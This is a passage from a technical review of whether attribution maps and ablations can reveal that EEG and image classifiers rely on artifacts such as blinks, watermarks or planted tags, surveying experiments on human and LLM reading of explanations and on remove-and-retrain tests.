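Researchers usually check the electrodes, the data cleaning and the code when an attribution map looks strange, but rarely when it looks plausible. Suppose that 100 classifiers rely on an artifact, and 30 of them give plausible maps at first. Their developers accept them, while the developers of the other 70 look for a fault and revise the classifier until the map looks right. If half of these revisions remove the artifact and half remove only its visible sign in the map, 35 classifiers are repaired and 65 still rely on the artifact. All 100 now have plausible maps, so the maps can no longer be used to tell which classifiers were repaired.

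Incentives can make people less willing to examine explanations. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and could see an AI system's predictions of who would default. Explanations could reveal that the system penalized women and non-White borrowers. When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions but avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations were presented as purely financial. A researcher who wants to publish a high accuracy has a similar reason not to look closely at an attribution map that seems to support it.

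### Experiments on how people read explanations

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, tested directly for confirmation bias. They asked 153 property experts how much an apartment's city, a balcony and the local share of Green voters raised or lowered its price. Some of the experts then saw a model's price predictions and SHAP values for these three features, and all the experts estimated again. The SHAP values influenced the new estimates about 50% more when they had the same sign as the expert's first estimate. The influence was about three times as strong when experts had been confident in their first estimate, but the difference was not statistically significant when they had not.

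An expert with good grounds for a belief can reasonably suspect a fault in an explanation that contradicts it, as a neuroscientist can with an implausible attribution map. Bauer and colleagues are therefore too strict when they argue that a rational reader would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it agreed with prior beliefs. But confirmation bias did lead to worse decisions in their other experiment, in which 607 laypeople decided whether to invest money with strangers on the basis of ten personal traits. Explanations made participants' existing distrust of highly competitive people too strong. When participants later decided without help, those who had seen explanations made the more profitable choice 56.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for those who had seen only predictions.

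Data scientists can also accept explanations that make little sense. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 of them a model that predicted income, with charts from either SHAP or a more transparent type of model. The exercise contained six common problems, and participants noticed 2.5 on average. For example, the researchers had changed the age of some high earners to 38, which produced a sharp spike in the charts that only four participants questioned. One participant wrote that they were "not sure why" age 38 mattered so much, but that the explanation "makes sense".

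In a survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues showed about half the participants charts with rearranged feature names, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions and rated the model as equally ready for use. One participant explained a scrambled chart with a story about education, marriage and full-time work. Participants with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and gave lower ratings for readiness. The survey is evidence of too much trust in charts generally, not only in those that match expectations.

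Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested separately how showing expected features and leaving out objectionable ones affect trust in a classifier, in *How do I fool you?*. They built a classifier to advise judges on bail. It used race and gender, which law students had said it should not use, and ignored previous time in jail and missed court dates, which the students had said it should use. Each of 41 students then saw either the classifier itself or one of three explanations of it, and answered whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it.

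| What the student saw | Objectionable features visible | Expected features visible | Share who trusted the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Explanation 2 | No | No | 70% |
| Explanation 3 | No | Yes | 88% |

All three explanations reproduced at least 97% of the classifier's outputs, and the researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed only correlations. With about ten students per group, the difference between 70% and 88% could come from one or two people. The effect of leaving out race and gender is much clearer. A chart of the top few EEG features poses a comparable risk if it shows theta and alpha but leaves out the eye and muscle channels ranked lower.

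Attributions can help experts who have something to check them against. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, asked eight sleep specialists to mark brief awakenings in overnight recordings that included EEG. The specialists then reviewed their work with a model's help. Seeing the model's attributions and confidence scores improved their median performance on individual events by about 30% compared with seeing only its answers. This measure compared their work with the clinical standard used to train the model, so it partly rewards agreement with the model. Still, the specialists could check each attribution against the recording, which a reader of one averaged scalp map cannot do.

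Some biases in reading explanations are small. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026) varied the order in which people saw correct and wrong explanations. The order had a limited effect on how often participants agreed with the model, and a small, inconsistent effect on the quality of their feedback.

### Readings written by language models

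Ma and Wang also give the most important channels, times and frequency bands to a large language model, which interprets them in a report for clinicians. Fixed instructions require the model to reason in neurophysiological terms, relate the attributions to the known functions of brain regions and rhythms, and state its confidence in uncertain inferences. Ma and Wang regard its assessment of how well the attributions match known physiology as supplementary evidence that the attributions are valid.

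The language model's report adds little evidence, because the model has learned the same textbook expectations that the researchers hold and is instructed to apply them. If it connects a high frontal theta score with mental effort, it is repeating the researchers' comparison, and it has no separate information about whether the theta came from the brain or from blinks. Ma and Wang do not use the report in their faithfulness measures or rankings, so it cannot distort those results.

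It could still make readers too confident. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people unsure whether they could solve a problem were the most likely to accept a wrong answer that came with a succinct explanation. Clinicians who know EEG but not attribution methods may be in a similar position. But prose can be less misleading than a chart for some readers. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined cases in which an AI system wrongly contradicted a participant's first choice. Text explanations led people without AI experience to switch to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time. Among people with experience, text did so 36.9% of the time and bar charts 59.0%.

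Researchers could test a language model's interpretations of attribution maps by giving it maps with scrambled channel names, or the patients' map labeled "healthy". If it explained these maps in physiological terms just as confidently, its explanation of the real map would be no evidence about the classifier.

### Fixing predictions in advance

Kaur and colleagues preregistered their survey, meaning that they recorded their analysis plan before analysing the data. The plan listed eight outcomes and the comparisons they would make for each. They later replaced one statistical test and reported the change, and they described their unplanned analyses as exploratory.

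A plan for an attribution study would specify the method, baseline, band limits and way of averaging, and what counts as a match. For example, a match might require theta at Fz to be among the ten highest of 320 features, with a positive score for high workload, in at least eight of ten training runs. Making these choices in advance prevents researchers from adjusting the analysis or the expected pattern to suit the result. A plan doesn't help if blinks would produce the same pattern. It is also less useful for a well-known public dataset, because the researchers may already know roughly what the map will look like.

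The plan should also list patterns that would count against the classifier. For workload, these could include higher theta scores on the forehead than at Fz, or gamma ranking first among the frequency bands. If Ma and Wang had listed a symmetrical frontal alpha map in advance, they would have had to count the one they found against the model instead of explaining it. Such a list covers only the artifacts that researchers have thought of. A sound classifier can also produce a listed pattern, for instance by using an eye channel to cancel noise, so a match is a reason to investigate and not proof of a fault.

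### Blind reading

Researchers could also hide the real map among decoys, so that an expert can't find physiology in it simply because they know it is the real one. They might train 19 more classifiers on the same recordings with shuffled labels, make a map for each in the same way, and ask the expert to pick the map that looks most like mental workload. An expert who could not tell the maps apart would pick the real one 5% of the time.

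The decoys have to resemble the real map in every other respect. If each recording has a single label, researchers should shuffle labels between whole recordings, not between individual windows. Otherwise the decoy maps may look noisier, and the expert could recognize the real one by its smoothness. A language model could read hundreds of maps this way, as long as its instructions did not identify the real one.

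Even if the expert chooses correctly, the classifier may still be relying on blinks, because shuffling the labels breaks their connection with blinks as well as with brain activity. If blinks drive the real classifier, its map may be the only one with strong frontal theta, and the expert will choose it. Decoys from classifiers known to rely on blinks would make the test harder. The share of these decoys that experts accepted as genuine would also estimate how often artifact-driven classifiers produce plausible maps, which is the missing term in the likelihood ratio.

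### Reporting every run

If researchers publish the attribution maps from every training run, method and baseline they tried, they cannot gain by choosing the best one. A reader who learns that three of 20 maps showed the expected pattern will judge those three differently. Publishing the numbers with the maps may also help. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), charts that stated the size and direction of each feature's effect in biased models improved readers' understanding by 0.68 standard deviations and reduced their trust by 0.26 standard deviations.

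Readers also benefit from being able to request specific comparisons. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more law students explore the bail classifier through several explanations, including how it treated different races and genders, and only one of the six trusted the classifier. Even in a full set of maps, an artifact that predicts the label in the underlying recordings can produce the expected pattern in every map.

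## Do attributions reveal artifacts that experimenters have planted?

To measure how often attribution maps expose a classifier's reliance on an artifact, researchers need classifiers that are known to rely on one. They can make such a classifier by planting an artifact in the training data. They train one network on data in which the artifact accompanies a particular label, and another on the same data without the artifact. After confirming that only the first network depends on the artifact, they compare the two networks' maps. Most of these experiments use images, where a planted mark has clear edges and the correct map is easy to define.

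### Tags, stripes and blur

In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used X-rays of hands (to estimate a child's stage of development), X-rays of knees (to grade arthritis) and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted one of three signals in the images of a single class. A hospital tag reading "MGH" and a pair of vertical stripes were easy to see, but the third signal, a blurred background, was hard to notice.

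To measure a network's reliance on a planted signal, they added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as reliant if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the planted signal. To count as normal, a network had to switch its prediction on fewer than 10% of the images for each of the three signals. This test doesn't use attributions, so it provides an independent check on them.

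They then computed maps with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the input), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They compared maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

When an image contains the tag, the correct map for a reliant network highlights only the tag. The table shows how closely the actual maps matched it, first for reliant networks and then for normal ones.

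| Method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 and 0.56 | 0.51 and 0.42 | 0.71 and 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 and 0.53 | 0.49 and 0.48 | 0.76 and 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 and 0.46 | 0.47 and 0.41 | 0.79 and 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 and 0.61 | 0.76 and 0.63 | 0.88 and 0.81 |

The second number in each pair measures false alarms, and it is never far below the first. For the dog photographs, the two are almost equal, and with the plain gradient, the normal networks' maps were closer to the tag-only map than the reliant networks' maps were. A researcher who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned little about whether the network used it. For the blur, the reliant networks' maps had a similarity of only 0.13 to 0.35 to the correct map, so a researcher who suspected the blur would probably not have found it.

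Adebayo and colleagues also considered a researcher who doesn't know about the artifact and examines only images without it. They compared the maps of reliant and normal networks on such images. In the tag experiments, the similarity was 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.32 to 0.42 for the other three methods. They concluded that the maps would not alert the researcher. That follows for guided backpropagation, but the other maps were only weakly similar by their own rule of thumb, so something about them had changed. To interpret the change, one would need to know how much the maps differ between two normal networks trained from different random starting weights. A researcher with a single network also has no normal one to compare it with.

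### What users did with the maps

In the same paper, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible artifacts. Besides attribution maps, the researchers tested two kinds of explanation. One measures how sensitive the network is to a concept, such as "hospital tag", that the user defines with example images. The other lists the training images that most influenced an output. The table gives the median ratings.

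| What participants saw | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Reliant network, no warning | Reliant network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who received a warning and saw concept scores rejected the reliant network. Those scores listed the planted signal by name, so participants more or less had the answer in front of them. Without a warning, participants who saw attribution maps rated the reliant network lower than those who saw only predictions (3 versus 4), a statistically significant difference. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so a team deciding whether to use the classifier in a hospital would not have had a clear verdict.

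### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more favourable conclusion by having a program read the maps. They planted a small square, a stripe or image-wide noise in two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes. For each artifact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. A second classifier learned to tell the two kinds apart from the integrated-gradients maps of 140 of these networks. They then tested it on new images and the other 60 networks, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

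| Planted artifact | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated clean images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 80% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83% | 69% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 72% | 61% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The unrelated images contained no artifact and belonged to classes that had never had one. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in the 3dshapes maps of these images that distinguished reliant networks from the others, yet the program almost always told them apart correctly. This may be because a network that can use a stripe learns less about shapes, which would affect how it processes every image.

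Cardozo and colleagues also criticised the similarity index. In a toy example with mostly blank images, a map of pure noise scored 0.965 against the correct map, out of a maximum of 1. The index can therefore make a useless map look good, and a value such as 0.65 can mean different things on different datasets. Comparing reliant and normal networks on the same images, as in the first table, partly avoids this problem.

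The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether a person can judge one network from its maps. Cardozo and colleagues asked whether the maps contain any trace of the artifact, and their program had 140 labelled examples of what reliance on that artifact looks like. A researcher with one EEG classifier has no such examples. To produce them, the researcher would have to know the artifact and be able to make recordings with and without it. Anyone who could do that could instead add the artifact to a recording and see how the classifier's output changes.

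A newer method, described in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025), needs only three networks: the one being audited, one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict the suspected shortcut, such as the patient's sex. The method divides each image into regions, ranks them by attribution and combines the rankings across the test set. If the audited network uses the shortcut, its ranking should resemble that of the network trained to predict the shortcut. In chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of faces, scores based on comparing the three networks tracked how strongly sex was correlated with the label in the training data. The method works even when people can't see the shortcut in an image, but someone still has to suspect the shortcut, label it and find enough data for a balanced training set.

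### The watermark on the horse photographs

The best-known success of attribution maps involves an artifact that nobody planted. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers that were trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs and recognised horses well. For one, a neural network, LRP highlighted the horse and rider. For the other, an older type of classifier, it highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

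The researchers then cut the tag out of horse pictures. This greatly weakened the older classifier's output for "horse" but barely changed the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's prediction changed from car to horse.

They also grouped the maps automatically by similarity, which revealed an artifact that they had missed when looking through maps for all 20 classes by eye. The neural network recognised aeroplanes partly from the padding that software had added to make the pictures square. For aeroplanes, this padding was usually plain blue, like the sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. Grouping shortens the search, but as *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) points out, a person still has to decide which groups reflect a shortcut.

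Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) reran the watermark case in *Feature salience* with the controls that the original lacked. They made three training sets from 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the first, 80% of dog photos and 20% of cat photos had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of the photos of each animal had the watermark, so it carried no information about the label. The third had no watermarks.

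Networks trained on the first set learned the shortcut. Their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen dog gets a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat, was 0.92 on similar pictures and 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the label. Yet all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three cases. Pixels in the watermarked area typically received about twice the average attribution when the watermark was there and about the average when it wasn't. Its presence in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio. Whether the watermark had predicted the label in training or had appeared equally often on cats and dogs explained 2% to 3%. The highest attributions came from networks trained on pictures without watermarks.

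Clark and colleagues then reversed the brightness encoding, so that dark pixels had high values. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate, but GradientSHAP and the version of LRP most similar to gradient times input now gave the watermarked area less attribution than the same area without a watermark. These methods were responding largely to the size of the input values. In raw EEG, blinks are so large that such a method could highlight them even if the classifier ignores them.

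The maps probably depend on the network more than this result suggests. Clark and colleagues discarded the signs of the attributions, which had also made trained and scrambled networks look alike in the 2018 randomization tests. They used one network design and default settings. In the horse photographs, LRP gave different maps of the same tag for two classifiers, although the classifiers were of very different kinds. Still, the new experiment shows that a highlighted watermark is weak evidence that a classifier relies on it. In the original case, it was the cutting and pasting that established that the classifier relied on the tag.

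### Why a watermark is the easy case

The horse tag was easy to find and confirm for three reasons. It sat in a corner, away from the horse. Anyone could recognise it and knew that it had nothing to do with horses. It was also a separate object, so the researchers could remove it without damaging anything else.

Other recent successes involve similar artifacts. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) put a coloured square in the corner of some pictures of dogs. As more dog pictures had the square, a larger share of the top-scoring pixels fell inside it. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers* (2026) is closer to EEG because it uses signals that unfold over time. It planted five kinds of sound, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. An automated search for recurring concepts in the explanations raised no false alarms. It described three of the four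 shortcuts clearly but reported the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound.

Artifacts that affect the whole input are harder for attributions to reveal. In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues darkened many pictures of animals and brightened many pictures of vehicles. When brightness stopped predicting the label, the networks' AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64, a much larger drop than for the watermark. For four of the five methods, the attribution given to brightness depended mainly on how bright the test picture was, whatever the network had learned. In an EEG study, a difference in electrode contact or muscle tension between conditions would resemble the brightness artifact more than the watermark.

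An artifact is also harder to identify when it overlaps with the real subject. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) discusses networks that detected a viral infection from chest X-rays. Their maps highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, the image edges and the outline of the heart in the same way as cloudy patches in the lungs. A radiologist can dismiss a letter immediately, but the outline of the heart is harder to judge because it is part of the body and also depends on how the patient was positioned.

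EEG maps are mostly of this second kind. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues found a suspicious pattern in recordings of imagined fist movements, where the models that generalised poorly focused on electrodes near the eyes. But they could not rule out that their successful models used brain activity related to eye movements. For another task, predicting how pleasant an emotion was, the maps were consistent across runs, but the researchers could not say what they meant.

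### Simulated EEG with a known answer

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, avoided this ambiguity by simulating the recordings. They placed artificial sources in a detailed model of the head, added noise and calculated the voltage at 62 electrodes over one second. In the first of three tasks, the classes differed mainly in the timing and direction of a brief voltage change. In the second, they differed in the frequency band of a burst of activity, and in the third, in whether the source was in the left or right half of the brain. The researchers knew when and where each signal reached the scalp, so they could compare it with the maps from twelve attribution methods. They also repeated the randomization tests by scrambling the labels and weights.

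| Method | Finds the signal in time | Finds it on the scalp | Map changes after scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, LRP, gradient times input | Well | Well | Yes |
| Plain gradient | Well | Well | Little |
| Grad-CAM | Poorly | Best, unless the signal is weak | Yes |
| Grad-CAM++ | Poorly | Well | Little |

DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity for a baseline input, did best overall. The plain gradient's failure matters because it was the most common method among the 33 EEG studies with explanations that Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal found in a literature search. The plain gradient had passed the randomization tests on images in 2018, so passing on one kind of data does not guarantee passing on another. Grad-CAM also cannot show which electrode a signal came from in the many EEG networks that combine electrodes in an early layer.

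For the frequency task, a correct map only had to mark the time of the burst, so a map of raw voltages could score perfectly without showing whether the network had used theta or alpha. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal acknowledge that it would still be hard to tell which feature of the signal produced the answer, and they suggest following the map with tests that disturb particular features.

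The simulation also had no shortcuts, because only the signal that the researchers planted carried information about the label. A network that classified well must therefore have used that signal. The results show which methods can locate a signal in noise, but not whether any method could distinguish frontal theta from blinks at the same electrodes, or a source in the left half of the brain from a glance to the left. Adding a simulated eye movement that predicts the label would test this, and the researchers propose studying such confounds.

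Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal describe an earlier study of real EEG recorded before a loss of balance. Grouping the Grad-CAM maps suggested that the network learned from artifacts when the researchers left them in the data, but not when they removed them. The best method may also depend on the network. The simulation used a small convolutional network, whereas Ma and Wang compared attribution methods on foundation models with a test that masked one stretch of time after another. All six methods agreed at least somewhat with the masking test for a model called BIOT, but none agreed well for LaBraM.

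### Training a classifier to have plausible maps

If implausible maps were a reliable sign of shortcuts, researchers might remove a shortcut by training the classifier to have a plausible map. An expert marks the region that should matter, called the mask, and training penalises the classifier for responding to anything outside it. In simplified form, training minimises

classification error + λ × Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

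where the sum runs over the features outside the mask and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) first tested this idea on artificial images containing one or two crosses, in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. A small box also indicated the number of crosses by which lower corner it was in, and the researchers swapped the corners in the test images. An ordinary network relied entirely on the box and had an AUC of 0 on the test images. Penalizing networks for using anything outside the crosses improved both their saliency maps and their test results, and networks with better maps tended to classify better.

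They then used real chest X-rays. In one dataset, the task was to detect an enlarged heart. In the training data, 90% of the healthy patients came from one hospital and 90% of the sick patients came from another. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image. In the other dataset, the task was to detect pneumonia, and the direction of the X-ray beam predicted the label. Experts had drawn boxes around the affected parts of the lungs. In both datasets, the test data reversed the shortcut. The table gives the AUC and the overlap between the mask and the highest-scoring pixels from integrated gradients, where 1 is perfect overlap.

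| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Penalise gradients outside the mask (GradMask) | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Penalise changes in internal activity when pixels outside are shuffled (ActDiff) | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Shuffle pixels outside the mask during training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
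| Ordinary, with no shortcut in the data | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.10 |

For the enlarged hearts, ActDiff gave by far the most plausible maps, which overlapped more than those of the network trained without any shortcut. But its AUC was only 0.73, compared with 0.93 for that network, and most of the damage from the shortcut remained even though the maps looked right. For pneumonia, ActDiff greatly improved the AUC while the maps got worse. Some of the smaller differences in the table are within the variation between training runs, and Viviano and colleagues note that their samples were small and the reversals extreme. They suggest that the shortcuts may also have existed inside the masks. Two hospitals' X-ray machines can differ in contrast across the whole image, including the heart.

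Later research on training with explanations has often used shortcuts that a mask can exclude. The benchmarks in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) include photographs of skin in which about half of the harmless growths have coloured patches beside them, which researchers can mark as background. Success on such images is little evidence of how a method would handle a shortcut in the same place as the real signal.

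Blink artifacts in frontal theta are a shortcut of that kind. The earlier workload classifier that relied only on theta at Fz would incur no penalty if the mask contained that feature, even if blinks alone had separated the tasks.

The penalty can also do harm. Even if a classifier used an eye channel only as a suppressor variable, to cancel blinks, a neuroscientist would probably leave that channel out of the mask. A strong penalty would then push the channel's weight to zero. The new classifier would have a more plausible map, with nothing at the eyes, but it would be less accurate, and blinks would now affect its output.

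## What do ablations of channels, regions and frequency bands add?

An ablation removes or corrupts part of the input and measures how the classifier's performance changes. If a steering classifier depends on eye movements, for example, removing the forehead electrodes should make it less accurate. This gives more direct evidence than most attribution maps because the researcher actually changes the input. But the result depends on how the researcher removes the electrodes and on what the remaining ones still record.

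### Removal with and without retraining

If a researcher removes a feature from the test data alone, the change in the existing classifier's accuracy shows how much that classifier relies on the feature. If the researcher also removes the feature from the training data and trains a new classifier, the change shows what information the remaining data hold. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020) makes the same distinction for images. A mask fitted to one fixed classifier marks the regions it relies on, while a mask fitted to many retrained classifiers marks every region that some classifier could use.

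Suppose that frontal theta is 45 under high workload and 35 under low, that parietal alpha is 8 and 12, and that windows with the same label do not vary. A classifier computes

f = 0.1 × theta − 0.2 × alpha − 2

and a positive output means high workload. The table shows what happens when a researcher replaces theta in the test data.

| Theta value given to the classifier | Output, high workload | Output, low workload | Accuracy |
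|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | +0.9 | −0.9 | 100% |
| Zero | −3.6 | −4.4 | 50% |
| Average (40) | +0.4 | −0.4 | 100% |

The alpha values alone distinguish the two windows perfectly. With theta set to its average, the classifier labels both correctly from alpha, and so would a new classifier trained only on alpha. With theta set to zero, the classifier outputs "low" every time. This makes theta look necessary, but zero is far outside the range of theta values in the training data.

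The original classifier does use theta, which supplies 0.5 of the 0.9 output in the high-workload window. If blinks caused the difference in theta, a person who blinked a lot during the easy task might have a theta of 45 and an alpha of 12. The classifier would then output +0.1, wrongly indicating high workload. An artifact can therefore mislead a classifier even if removing it does not reduce accuracy on the original data.

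### Remove-and-retrain tests

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much unnatural inputs can distort an ablation. Their network recognised photographs from ImageNet, a large standard collection, with 76.7% accuracy. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in the test pictures with a constant value reduced accuracy to 0.5%. Networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Lost information accounts for about 13 points of the fall, and most of the rest came from testing the network on pictures unlike those it was trained on.

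"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" introduced a test of attribution methods called remove-and-retrain. The test removes each method's highest-scoring pixels from the training and test images, then measures the accuracy of five new networks trained from scratch on the altered images. If a method finds the pixels that matter, removing them should lower accuracy more than removing random pixels. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random choice. Averaging the squared attributions from many noisy copies of the input, or taking their variance, did much better.

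In a small artificial dataset from the same paper, only four of the 16 features carry information about the label, but all 16 contain the same noise. A linear model can therefore use the other 12 as suppressor variables, which cancel the noise. If a researcher removes those 12 without retraining the model, accuracy falls quickly because the noise no longer cancels. With retraining, accuracy holds until informative features are removed. A retrained EEG classifier might similarly compensate for a missing eye channel by using another electrode to cancel blinks.

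Retraining also has drawbacks. It tests a new classifier rather than the one under investigation, and if several features hold the same information, as neighbouring electrodes do, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. Hooker and colleagues recommend removing features in stages and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy.

The result of an ablation also depends on how the removed pixels are arranged. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each picture of a bird and retrained a network to name the species. The network was 71% accurate when the removed pixels were scattered at random and 28% accurate when they formed a single rectangle, because scattered removal leaves neighbouring pixels in place. Blurring an attribution map cannot add information about the network, but it makes the removed pixels clump together, and it improved the map's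 remove-and-retrain score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

EEG researchers have adopted the procedure. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) removes features in order of their average relevance and compares the result with random orders. A random order is probably too easy a comparison for a map that highlights a cluster of neighbouring electrodes. A fairer comparison would remove a cluster of the same size and shape elsewhere on the head.

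### Heartbeats and fist movements

Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues combined attribution maps with both kinds of ablation. They used LRP to explain LaBraM, starting with a task where they knew which electrode should matter most. They marked a 20-millisecond window around each heartbeat and trained the model to find these windows from the EEG alone. The heart's voltage is strongest at the electrode nearest the heart, which in their recordings was Iz, low on the back of the head. The model reached a balanced accuracy of 75%, where guessing gives 50%, and the maps from all five training runs showed the relevance at Iz.

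This check shows that LRP can locate a signal with one obvious source. But the heartbeat is an easy case, like the tag on the horse photographs, and it does not show whether LRP could separate two sources that reach the same electrodes.

The main test used public recordings from PhysioNet, an archive of medical signals, in which 106 people closed their left or right fist or imagined doing so. No one appeared in both the training and test sets. The researchers trained LaBraM five times in each of three ways: adapting the whole pretrained model, training only a new output stage, and starting from scratch. Only two of the 15 runs, both of which adapted the whole pretrained model, exceeded 70% balanced accuracy. The others were close to chance.

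The maps from the failing runs highlighted electrodes around the eyes, such as AF7, AF8, Fp1 and Fp2. The maps from the successful runs differed between left and right, as they should for a task about hands, but they highlighted electrodes at the temples and the sides of the forehead. The outermost of these electrodes lie closer to regions linked to eye movements than to those for the hand, according to a published map of the brain's movement areas.

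Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues suggest that the failing runs picked up eye movements towards the marker on the screen, a shortcut that did not carry over to new people. But a classifier that had learned to detect such glances should have done better than chance on new people, because the marker was on the side of the required fist for everyone and a glance to the left shifts the voltage in the same direction in everyone. The failing runs may instead have memorised peculiarities of the training participants' eye activity, which would fit the researchers' other description of them as overfitted. If so, the successful runs are more likely than the failing ones to have used a real shortcut.

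### Perturbation scores for the fist classifier

To check that the maps were faithful, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues ablated channels at test time in the best run. They ranked the channels by relevance, replaced ten of them one after another with an average value, and recorded the output f after each replacement. Their score is

average over windows of sign(f(x)) × 1/(L + 1) × Σₛ (f(x) − f(x⁽ˢ⁾))

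where x⁽ˢ⁾ is the window after s replacements and L is 10. A positive output means one hand and a negative output the other, so multiplying by the sign makes any move towards the opposite answer count as positive. A higher score means that the ranking found channels with more influence.

| Ranking of the channels | Score |
|---|---|
| LRP, separately for each window | 0.80 |
| LRP, one averaged map for all windows | 0.39 |
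| Gradient times input, separately for each window | 0.34 |
| Gradient times input, one averaged map | 0.10 |
| Random | 0.05 |

The averaged LRP map, the kind researchers publish, did much better than a random ranking but only half as well as the separate maps. The scores support the claim that the best run depended on the highlighted channels. They don't cover the failing runs, which Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues did not test this way, and they can't identify the source of the signal in a highlighted channel.

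### Retraining without the suspect electrodes

The researchers then chose ten suspect electrodes, five on each side of the head: T9, T7, FT7, FC5 and C5 on the left, and T10, T8, FT8, FC6 and C6 on the right. They trained 20 new models with all the electrodes, 20 with only these ten and 20 without them.

| Electrodes available | Mean balanced accuracy | Share of the advantage over guessing |
|---|---|---|
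| All | 0.664 | 100% |
| Only the ten suspects | 0.635 | 82% |
| All except the ten suspects | 0.584 | 51% |

The ten electrodes held most of the useful information, and the small difference between the first two rows could easily be chance. The two lower shares add up to 133%, so some of the information must be available in both the ten electrodes and the rest. Removing the ten caused a statistically significant loss (p = 0.028).

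The means combine runs that worked with runs that did not. With all the electrodes, the median was 0.736, but a quarter of the runs scored 0.545 or less. Without the suspect electrodes, the median was 0.530, and three quarters of the runs scored 0.609 or less. Removing these electrodes may therefore have made training succeed less often, as well as lowering the score a successful model could reach.

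Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues say the result supports their suspicion that the models relied on facial and eye-related areas of the motor cortex. But they did not remove ten other electrodes for comparison, so the experiment does not show how much of the loss was specific to these ten. They also kept the electrodes around the eyes, and removing those would have tested whether eye voltage helped. The ten they did remove can pick up eye movements, jaw muscle activity and the brain's control of either.

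### Expected and control regions

Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Beyond Accuracy*, which appeared in the same month. They tested six EEG foundation models and EEGNet, a small network trained from scratch, on ten datasets, always using data from people whom the model had not seen in training. They left one foundation model, BIOT, out of the later analyses because it learned almost none of the tasks.

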